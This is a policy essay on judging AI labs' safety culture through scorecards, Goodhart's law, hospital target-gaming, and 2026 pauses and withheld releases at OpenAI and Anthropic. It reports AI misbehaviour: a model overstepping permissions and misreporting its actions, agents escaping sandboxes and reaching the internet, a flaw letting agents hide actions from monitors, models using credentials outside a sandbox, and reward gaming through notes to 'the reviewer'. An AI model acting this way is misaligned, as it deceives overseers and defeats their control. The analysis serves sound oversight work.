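| Decisions | Reviewers have delayed or changed launches that executives wanted | Executives decide first and reviewers approve afterwards |
| Budgets | The safety team keeps its staff and compute when other teams are short | The safety team loses them first |
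| Arguments | Staff cite the policy in disputes and sometimes win | Few people outside the policy team know what it requires |
| Appointments | The lab fills vacancies quickly and the new head keeps the old powers | The post stays empty or loses its powers |
| Revisions | The lab explains a change before it knows which models will benefit | The lab loosens a rule as a model is about to break it |

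Reversed decisions are probably the best evidence that a review board has real power. Suppose a board with real power would reject or change 1 in 10 of the launches it reviews, while a powerless one would approve everything. The powerful board would have only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of approving 20 launches in a row. An outsider who initially thought the two kinds of board equally likely should therefore be about 89% sure, after 20 straight approvals, that the board was powerless. In practice she should be less sure, because staff who expect a powerful board to object will fix or withdraw weak proposals before review. She would also need to know what staff changed to get approval.

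Budgets are easier to measure but can mislead. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job uses. That is a real sacrifice while compute is scarce, and it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI kept devoting that much compute to monitoring after public attention had moved on. The Superalignment team's experience shows why a budget that a lab has only announced is much weaker evidence.

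Outsiders see few of these traces. Appointments and policy revisions often become public, but they are the most ambiguous evidence, as the Preparedness team's history shows. Safety committee minutes would reveal much more, but labs do not publish them.

Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If the committee overrules OpenAI's executives, however, outsiders may never find out unless the company or a committee member tells them.

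## What happens when outsiders grade labs on visible indicators?

Few people have time to read every lab's policies, system cards and press coverage, so several organisations do it for them and publish grades that make labs easy to compare. But a lab that cares about its grade has a reason to concentrate on what the graders can see. They see little of its safety culture, so in principle its grade could rise while the lab became less careful.

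### The AI Safety Index

Seven experts, most of them academics, graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, benchmark results and news reports. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey about matters they seldom publish, such as how they treat whistleblowers and what they test before using a model internally.

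The indicators fall into six areas, and each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators within an area however they chose. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, then averaged the experts' grades for each area and averaged the six area scores.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Governance | Existential safety | Overall grade in December 2025 | Answered the survey |
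|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− | D | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | Not graded | No |

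The industry as a whole was weakest in "existential safety," which covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. A C+ requires 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If three experts graded each area, one of them could have kept OpenAI at C+ by giving it a B− instead of a C in a single area. xAI's fall is more substantial because its score is now 0.65, well below the 1.0 required for a D.

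Only a few of the indicators concern safety culture directly. One is whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, judged by leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third-party evidence. Others record easily visible acts, such as signing the European Union's code of practice or answering the institute's own survey. Another is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute, though a careful lab could disagree with its call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

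The Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of these limits. It cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. It also warns that its focus on practices it can observe and document may lead it to undervalue safety culture.

Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Human graders can correct for such a gap between policy and practice if someone has already made the practice public.

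### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much companies disclose. It scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, and the rest cover the model itself and what happens after its release.

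The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for another six from public information and used AI agents to find material they had overlooked. They then scored all 13 and gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
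| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 17-point fall in the average is hard to interpret. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre that runs the index, the team had added indicators, made several old ones stricter, and changed which companies it scored. A company could therefore have lost points while disclosing as much as before, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises readers to treat the comparison with care.

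Some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. A tougher test alone would not obviously explain such different losses.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether IBM's managers would delay a launch over an ambiguous test result.

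### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

If only careful labs publish long system cards, a card's length is a fair guide to how careful the lab is. Once graders award points for length, careless labs will write long cards too.

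The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the pupils answers to specific test questions. The scores stopped reflecting what the pupils had learned, as Goodhart's law would predict, and the pupils also lost teaching time.

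### How grades can draw effort away from hidden work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why such distortion can happen even if nobody cheats. In their model, an employee has several tasks and limited time, and the employer can measure only some of the tasks. If the employer rewards those, the employee spends more time on them and neglects the others. Teachers whose pay depended on test scores, for instance, might spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a flat wage, because most people will do some of every task without a bonus.

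Suppose a lab has 10 units of effort to spend on safety. Each unit of visible work, such as writing policies and publishing test results, reduces risk by 1. Each unit of hidden work, such as following up ambiguous alerts, reduces it by 3. Graders see only the visible work and award one point per unit.

| Visible effort | Hidden effort | Grade | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 + (3 × 5) = 20 |
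| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 + (3 × 1) = 12 |

Moving 4 units into visible work raises the lab's grade by 80% but cuts its risk reduction by 40%. Everything the lab publishes may still be accurate and useful.

Let *a* be the value a lab places on one unit of risk reduction and *g* the value it places on one grade point. A unit of visible effort is worth *a* + *g* to the lab and a unit of hidden effort is worth 3*a*, so the lab will prefer visible work when *g* > 2*a*. A lab that cares a lot about risk will keep doing the hidden work, accept a lower grade, and rank below a less careful lab that mainly wants a good reputation.

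The example assumes that the lab's total effort is fixed. If grading pressured the lab to do more, it could keep 9 units of visible work and match its original risk reduction by adding about 3.7 units of hidden work, for a total of 12.7. Grading would also help if a lab had been doing no safety work, since even visible work reduces risk a little. Nobody knows whether hidden work at real labs is three times as useful as visible work, or more useful at all.

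### Waiting times in English hospitals

The National Health Service in England provides some of the best evidence of how organisations respond to grades. From 2001, the government gave the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services, known as trusts, an annual rating of zero to three stars. Waiting times counted heavily towards the ratings, and chief executives of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs.

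Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by mid-2004.

Some of the improvement was not real. Hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours of bringing them inside. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. For 2004–05, trusts reported meeting the target for 96% of emergency patients, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. Patients may misjudge their waits, but that seems unlikely to explain a 19-percentage-point gap.

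Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some longer response times to below eight minutes. The services also had discretion over which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

The closest parallel to the multitask model is an eye hospital in Bristol. It met its target for new patients' first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its own clinicians found that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight over two years as a result. The hospital saw new patients sooner, so an auditor who checked only the target would have found nothing wrong.

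In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), however, Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which did not punish missed targets in the same way, and concluded that the English targets had shortened waits for planned treatment. They found no general sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or discharged patients in worse health. The damage in Bristol may therefore have been exceptional. Waiting times are easy to define and matter directly to patients, whereas a long safety policy is worth little unless it changes what a lab does.

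### What is known about gaming at AI labs

Labs choose what to report. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations of their models but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model did well because the answers were in its training data.

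The labs' testing also leaves out some risks. The Future of Life Institute reports that, for the flagship models it assessed, no company had run human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do something dangerous. One of its experts complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not explain how they choose which risks to examine. A lab may omit a test because it is expensive or because the science is immature, so an omission does not prove that the lab was hiding a bad result.

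The best-documented case of a lab tailoring a model to a ranking involves a capability ranking, not a safety one. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its new Llama 4 model in a popular leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed from the model people could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before the launch. A high rank there helps sell a model, so the incentive to tailor one was probably much stronger than it would be for any safety grade.

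Safety benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's behaviour, have a different weakness, in that scores on some of them rise with a model's general capability. For *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of models a capability score, based on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Several of the correlations were high, including around 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A lab could therefore make its model look safer on these tests just by making it more capable.

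Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety. This can happen without deceit, because the model really does repeat fewer misconceptions. Scores on some benchmarks, including tests of bias, had little to do with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. The AI Safety Index uses several safety benchmarks to grade companies on current harms. If some of those benchmarks track capability, the leading labs have an advantage in that area that doesn't come from taking more care.

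Graders also depend on labs to describe themselves. The companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index scored much higher than the others. Perhaps open companies are more willing to write reports, but a company that writes its own can also make sure it covers every indicator. Still, writing the report does not seem to be decisive. The researchers had to compile Anthropic's, and Anthropic earned nearly every point that OpenAI did, plus several that OpenAI missed.

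Nobody has shown that a lab moved people or computing power from hidden safety work to visible work to raise a grade. Outsiders would need a lab's internal budgets to check this. Former employees who have criticised labs have mostly complained about pressure to ship products.

The scores give little sign that labs are trying hard to please the graders. If they were, their grades should be rising, but Meta was the only company whose grade in the AI Safety Index improved between December 2025 and July 2026. In the transparency index, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. For now, labs' indifference to the grades may be a bigger problem than attempts to game them, though that could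 change if regulators, insurers or large customers began to rely on the grades.

### What scorecards can achieve

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure", and there is some evidence that scorecards can do this. In 2024, the companies in the transparency index published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. For the AI Safety Index, Meta and Google DeepMind supplied details of whistleblowing arrangements that neither had published as a full policy. Such disclosure is useful even if a company only wants a better grade.

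It is hard to show that a scorecard made a company safer. Meta's grade improved after it published a more detailed safety framework, for example, but it also had new leadership and faced legal deadlines in California and the European Union, either of which could have prompted it to publish the framework.

Questionnaires also make a company's silence easier to interpret, because outsiders know that it received the questions and chose not to answer. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the participation of five companies in the December 2025 survey "a win for transparency". Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not.

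A refusal can still have an innocent explanation. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, and some of the indicators are better suited to a lab that controls its own model. But this does not explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says his staff contacted the company "many, many times".

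Anthropic did not submit a report to the transparency index in 2025 either, although it had submitted one the year before and later completed the safety survey. The share of companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM. Because so many companies refused, outsiders can infer little about a particular lab from its refusal.

A very low grade is probably more informative than a high one, because a careless lab can earn points by publishing documents, while a careful lab has little reason not to publish them. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a safety framework by June 2026, although doing so would have been easy. The institute notes that Chinese regulation relies less on voluntary public commitments, so the lack of a framework is weaker evidence of neglect for the three Chinese companies than for Mistral.

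### How graders could make gaming harder

Graders can change the indicators before labs learn to exploit them, as the Stanford team did in 2025, but scores from different years are then no longer comparable. The AI Safety Index kept 35 indicators from its previous edition so that readers could follow each company over time, but companies can also prepare for indicators that stay the same. Graders could reduce this trade-off by scoring companies on both the old and new indicators for one year.

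Graders can also make the scoring less predictable. Bevan and Hood recommended this for hospitals, so that managers would not know exactly how inspectors would measure them. The AI Safety Index is already somewhat unpredictable, because companies do not know how each expert will weight the indicators. But this also means that outsiders cannot reproduce the grades, and a company with a poor grade can more easily dismiss it as opinion.

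Random checks attack the problem more directly, because they give hidden work a chance of counting. In the example of the lab with 10 units of effort, suppose that graders inspect its hidden work with probability *q* and, when they do, award 3 points for each unit. With *v* units of visible work and *h* units of hidden work, the lab can expect a grade of

*v* + 3*qh*

A lab that moves one unit of work from visible to hidden loses 1 point and gains 3*q* on average, where *q* is its chance of being inspected, so the move raises its score if *q* is greater than 1/3. If each hidden unit earned 9 points, inspecting slightly more than one lab in nine would be enough to make the move worthwhile. In 2002, a public auditor in England did something similar by spot-checking waiting-list records at 41 hospital trusts. It found signs of deliberate misreporting at three trusts and reporting errors at 19.

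The English auditor had a legal right to see the records. The people who grade AI labs have no such right, but they can at least test the models themselves instead of relying on the labs' results. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A lab cannot withhold a bad result from such a tracker, though it could train its next model to do well on any benchmark whose contents are public. The tracker also doesn't measure how managers responded to what they knew about the models.

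Asking people who had no stake in the rating exposed the hospitals' figures, and it may be the most promising check on safety culture too. Graders could survey a lab's staff anonymously and compare their answers with the company's. They could ask, for example, whether anyone had postponed a safety test in the past six months to meet a launch date. Managers could not easily fake hundreds of answers, but they could pressure staff to answer positively, and employees who own shares in the lab also have a stake in its reputation. Surveys also miss the assumptions that staff no longer notice, as Schein warned.

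Auditors may get better access to labs before graders do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors check only whether a lab has the right documents and procedures, their reports will have the same limitation as the scorecards.

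## What does a pause or a withheld release prove?

A lab that stops training a model, or keeps a finished one off the market, loses time and usually revenue. This makes a pause more promising evidence of safety culture than a published policy or a good grade. But a lab may also stop because of an embarrassing incident, a government order, a shortage of chips or a product that isn't ready. Five questions help outsiders choose between these explanations:

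- What did the lab give up?
- Was it free to carry on?
- Could outsiders confirm that it had stopped?
- Would a careless lab have done the same?
- How did the pause end?

Anthropic and OpenAI provided five cases in 2026.

| Case | What stopped | The lab's stated reason | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | General release, from April 7 | The model's hacking ability, and a head start for defenders | Mythos 5.2 is still mainly for approved organisations, but the public can use the same model with stricter safeguards |
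| Anthropic: summer pause | External hacking tests and higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Time to fix containment and monitoring | Tests and most training had resumed by August 31, when some environments were still paused |
| OpenAI: August pause | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and the largest run until August 28 | Time to improve monitoring, alignment and security | Over |
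| OpenAI: September pause | Training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | A research model had reached the internet | Over |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | The model overstepped its permissions and misreported its actions | Scrapped, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on November 17 |

*The Deferral Trap*, a publication on how organisations govern their use of AI, reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with a 244-page system card but did not intend to release the model to the public. Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems before less careful developers had similar models.

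The training pauses mainly concerned reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. During RL, a very capable model can have access to tools and networks, so the training carries some of the same risks as the tests in which agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

### What the labs gave up

Nearly all the evidence of cost comes from the labs themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) says that the company's new security standards have "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it puts no figure on the delays. OpenAI deserves credit for the roughly 20% extra computing power that its new monitoring uses, because that expense continues after the pause. But the 20% figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company says the amount varies substantially between workloads.

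The length of the pauses roughly indicates how much time was lost. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, for a total of 25 days, or a third of the 75 days between the launches of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The largest training run waited longer than two weeks in August, but Fortune (2026) reported that smaller runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI could also have used the idle chips for other work.

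OpenAI gave up a model that was better than its existing ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has presented new models in the past. OpenAI had planned to release Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved flagship.

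But OpenAI had a substitute, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched at the conference and described as close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost. The prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) fit the cost claim. Sol cost $2 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and $10 per million tokens of output, while the prices for GPT-6 Astra work out at $10 and $50.

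Developers who came to the conference for something new therefore still got it, so OpenAI sacrificed less. It probably still sacrificed something, because customers who moved from Astra to Sol paid a fifth as much per token. Its decision would have been better evidence of its safety culture if it had had nothing else to launch that week.

### Government orders and the labs' own rules

Anthropic appears to have chosen to restrict Mythos Preview in April, but it had much less choice about suspending two newer models in June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Trump administration barred non-US nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from using those models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both for everyone the next day, perhaps because it could not check each user's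 nationality. On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 was back on general sale by July 1.

The suspension was probably expensive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. But the cost isn't evidence about Anthropic's safety culture, because a careless lab would have had to obey the same order.

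OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is harder to interpret. In late June, the company gave the model only to "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly because the government had asked it to. Without that report, outsiders might have taken the limited release as a sign of OpenAI's own caution. A June 2 executive order had also asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before a general release. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a notice about a TechCrunch article, refers to a lack of transparency in how the government evaluates and approves models. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a lab or the government decided to hold back a model.

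There is less reason to suspect a government request behind the Astra delay that OpenAI announced on August 7. A White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI's own safety policy, which it has to follow under SB 53, required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI could still choose how to classify Astra, and it acted when it could not rule out the "Critical" level for hacking, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it.

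OpenAI seems to have had more freedom in deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a law or a danger threshold forced the company to scrap it.

### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders can confirm that a product has not been released much more easily than they can confirm that a lab has stopped training. Anyone could see that Mythos Preview was not on general sale, and the Glasswing partners could test whether it was as good at finding flaws as Anthropic claimed. But they could not see whether Anthropic had other reasons for restricting it.

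Outsiders mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own account of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report did not name them, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. Readers therefore could not look up how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same tests. Gray Swan's tracker offers a partial check. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely exploits loopholes, but exploiting loopholes is only one form of misbehaviour.

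The labs announced their training pauses late. OpenAI disclosed its August pause only after it had ended. It stopped work again on September 20, told the public on September 25 and resumed on October 1, but did not announce the resumption until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on its statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

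On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On August 31, Anthropic revealed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its own higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after the July incidents. Most of that pause was over by then, but it was probably still under way, or had barely ended, when the Axios article appeared. The two statements can both be true, because Anthropic paused only some environments. But a reader in mid-August would reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had stopped some of its training and Anthropic had not.

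Outsiders with more access to OpenAI could not resolve every question either. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

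### Would a careless lab have done the same?

Even a careless lab would probably have paused testing after its models broke into other companies' systems. A second break-in would have been humiliating and legally dangerous, and state attorneys general were already looking into the first. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but outsiders cannot know what the company would have done without the attack.

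Pausing external hacking tests is particularly weak evidence of a good safety culture, because a careless lab might welcome a few weeks without outside testers. Anthropic's decision to also pause some RL environments is more informative, because its July incidents had happened in tests run by a contractor, and it could have fixed those tests without pausing any of its own training.

A chip shortage might explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, since a large model needs far less computing power if only selected partners can use it. No published evidence shows that this was the motive, and the explanation fits badly with what Anthropic did later. In September it released the same model as Fable 5.1 for the general public and Mythos 5.1 for approved users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The two differ in their safeguards.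 A company that only wanted to save chips would have had little reason to sell the model to everyone and restrict the version with fewer safeguards. A shortage could still have influenced the April decision.

Publicity is a plausible motive for the Mythos announcement, but it explains the end of GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI did use the occasion to say that people want AI companies to develop the technology safely, and to call for industry-wide state rules. But few companies would seek publicity by admitting that their new model was more deceptive than the old one.

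Concern for commercial quality is a stronger alternative explanation for that decision. Businesses do not want an agent that starts work without permission and then misreports what it did, so a careless lab might also have scrapped the model. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the decision about what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that its customers loved.

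Even so, it compares well with the company's conduct in April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. The company promised afterwards to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it appears to have kept that promise in September 2026. The evidence was easier to act on this time because the model had done worse in formal evaluations, whereas in 2025 the model had only seemed slightly off to some testers.

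### How the pauses ended

A lab that pauses to fix a problem should be able to say what it fixed, and the problem should not return soon after work resumes. OpenAI said it restarted its largest run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. These were partly meant to keep a single compromised system from giving a model internet access. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to work offline got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

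This suggests that OpenAI resumed before it had finished the repairs. The company had said in August that it had only "started implementing" some of the requirements, so the failure did not contradict its account, but it is unclear why the training could not wait. The new monitoring worked better. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it raised an alert after 15 minutes, within OpenAI's target of 30. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had the highest priority, they took about five times as long as the rules allowed, though they still acted much faster than their colleagues had before the Hugging Face attack.

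OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's admission that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it then patched the software and tightened the network, and that it found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. This is a more convincing end to a pause than the one in August, because OpenAI described what it had tested and published embarrassing results.

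The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed less than seven weeks after training resumed. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that it was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's own evaluation, and that OpenAI tightened its limits on risky hacking requests. The pauses had delayed OpenAI's progress towards more powerful models without changing its direction.

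Anthropic has loosened its restriction gradually. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, and large business customers can use it through a product that scans their code for flaws. On November 30, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access for approved security teams in the American public sector. This sequence fits the stated aim of giving defenders a head start, but it would also suit a company trying to sell its best model to as many customers as it safely could.

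Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's models behave better than they did before its summer pause. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often each model used files or credentials from outside it. The rate was 39% for the original Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the newest models also said more often than its other recent models that they suspected they were being tested. They may therefore behave worse when they believe that nobody is testing them.

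### Pauses that nobody demanded

A pause after a public incident is weaker evidence that a lab is careful than a pause no outsider would have asked for. Suppose 95% of careful labs and 80% of careless ones would pause after a well-known break-in. An outsider who gives a lab a 50% chance of being careful should raise that to only 54% when it pauses. Suppose also that in any given year, 30% of careful labs and 5% of careless ones would stop important work over a problem only they knew about. Learning of such a pause would raise her estimate from 50% to 86%.

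But she will rarely learn of such a pause. If outsiders hear about one pause in five, they would hear of one at 6% of careful labs and 1% of careless labs each year. Hearing of none would lower her belief that a lab is careful only from 50% to 49%, so the lack of an announced pause would be very weak evidence that the lab is careless.

Anthropic's post of August 31 describes several decisions of this kind. In February, the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat. It had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. During the freeze, it found faults in more than 10% of them and reinstated those only after repairs.

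Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent two months on this, Anthropic gave up about 25 engineer-years of product work. This is the most concrete evidence of a sacrifice in any of the labs' decisions, and Anthropic made the decision before the incidents that put it under pressure.

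Anthropic benefited from some of this work, because a model that cheats in training is likely to be a worse product and better security protects the company from theft. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's own account of the work, although hundreds of its employees would know if the story about the engineers were false. The post also includes unflattering details, such as the admission that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments.

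Anthropic published the account a month after disclosing its models' intrusions, when it had a strong reason to show that it had been careful. Without the intrusions, it might never have mentioned the three lost days in February. Other labs may have discarded training runs that outsiders still don't know about.

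## Is giving up discretion better evidence than a promise?

Most published safety policies leave the lab with discretion, meaning the freedom to decide, reinterpret or revise its safety rules by itself. A lab that pauses voluntarily, for example, can decide on its own to resume. Giving some of that discretion to a trust, a court or a regulator may be better evidence of a lab's priorities than promising to use it well.

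### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economist Thomas Schelling gave an extreme example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that she will go to the police. She promises to keep quiet and may well mean it. But once she is free, she will have no reason to keep her word, and both of them know it. Schelling's solution is for her to confess to something shameful. This makes her safer because it gives the kidnapper the power to expose her if she talks, so he can let her go.

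Schelling saw the same logic in business. Companies don't want to be sued, but one that couldn't be sued would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not enforce its promise to repay.

Well-meaning governments have this problem too, as Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government announces that it will not build flood defences on a flood plain, to keep people from living there. But people expect it to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is the best plan when the government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott's work showed that discretion can be worse than a rule, because people act on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Until 1977, as Fischer (1988) explains, discretion had seemed at least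 as good as any rule, since a policymaker who was free to choose could always do what the rule would have required.

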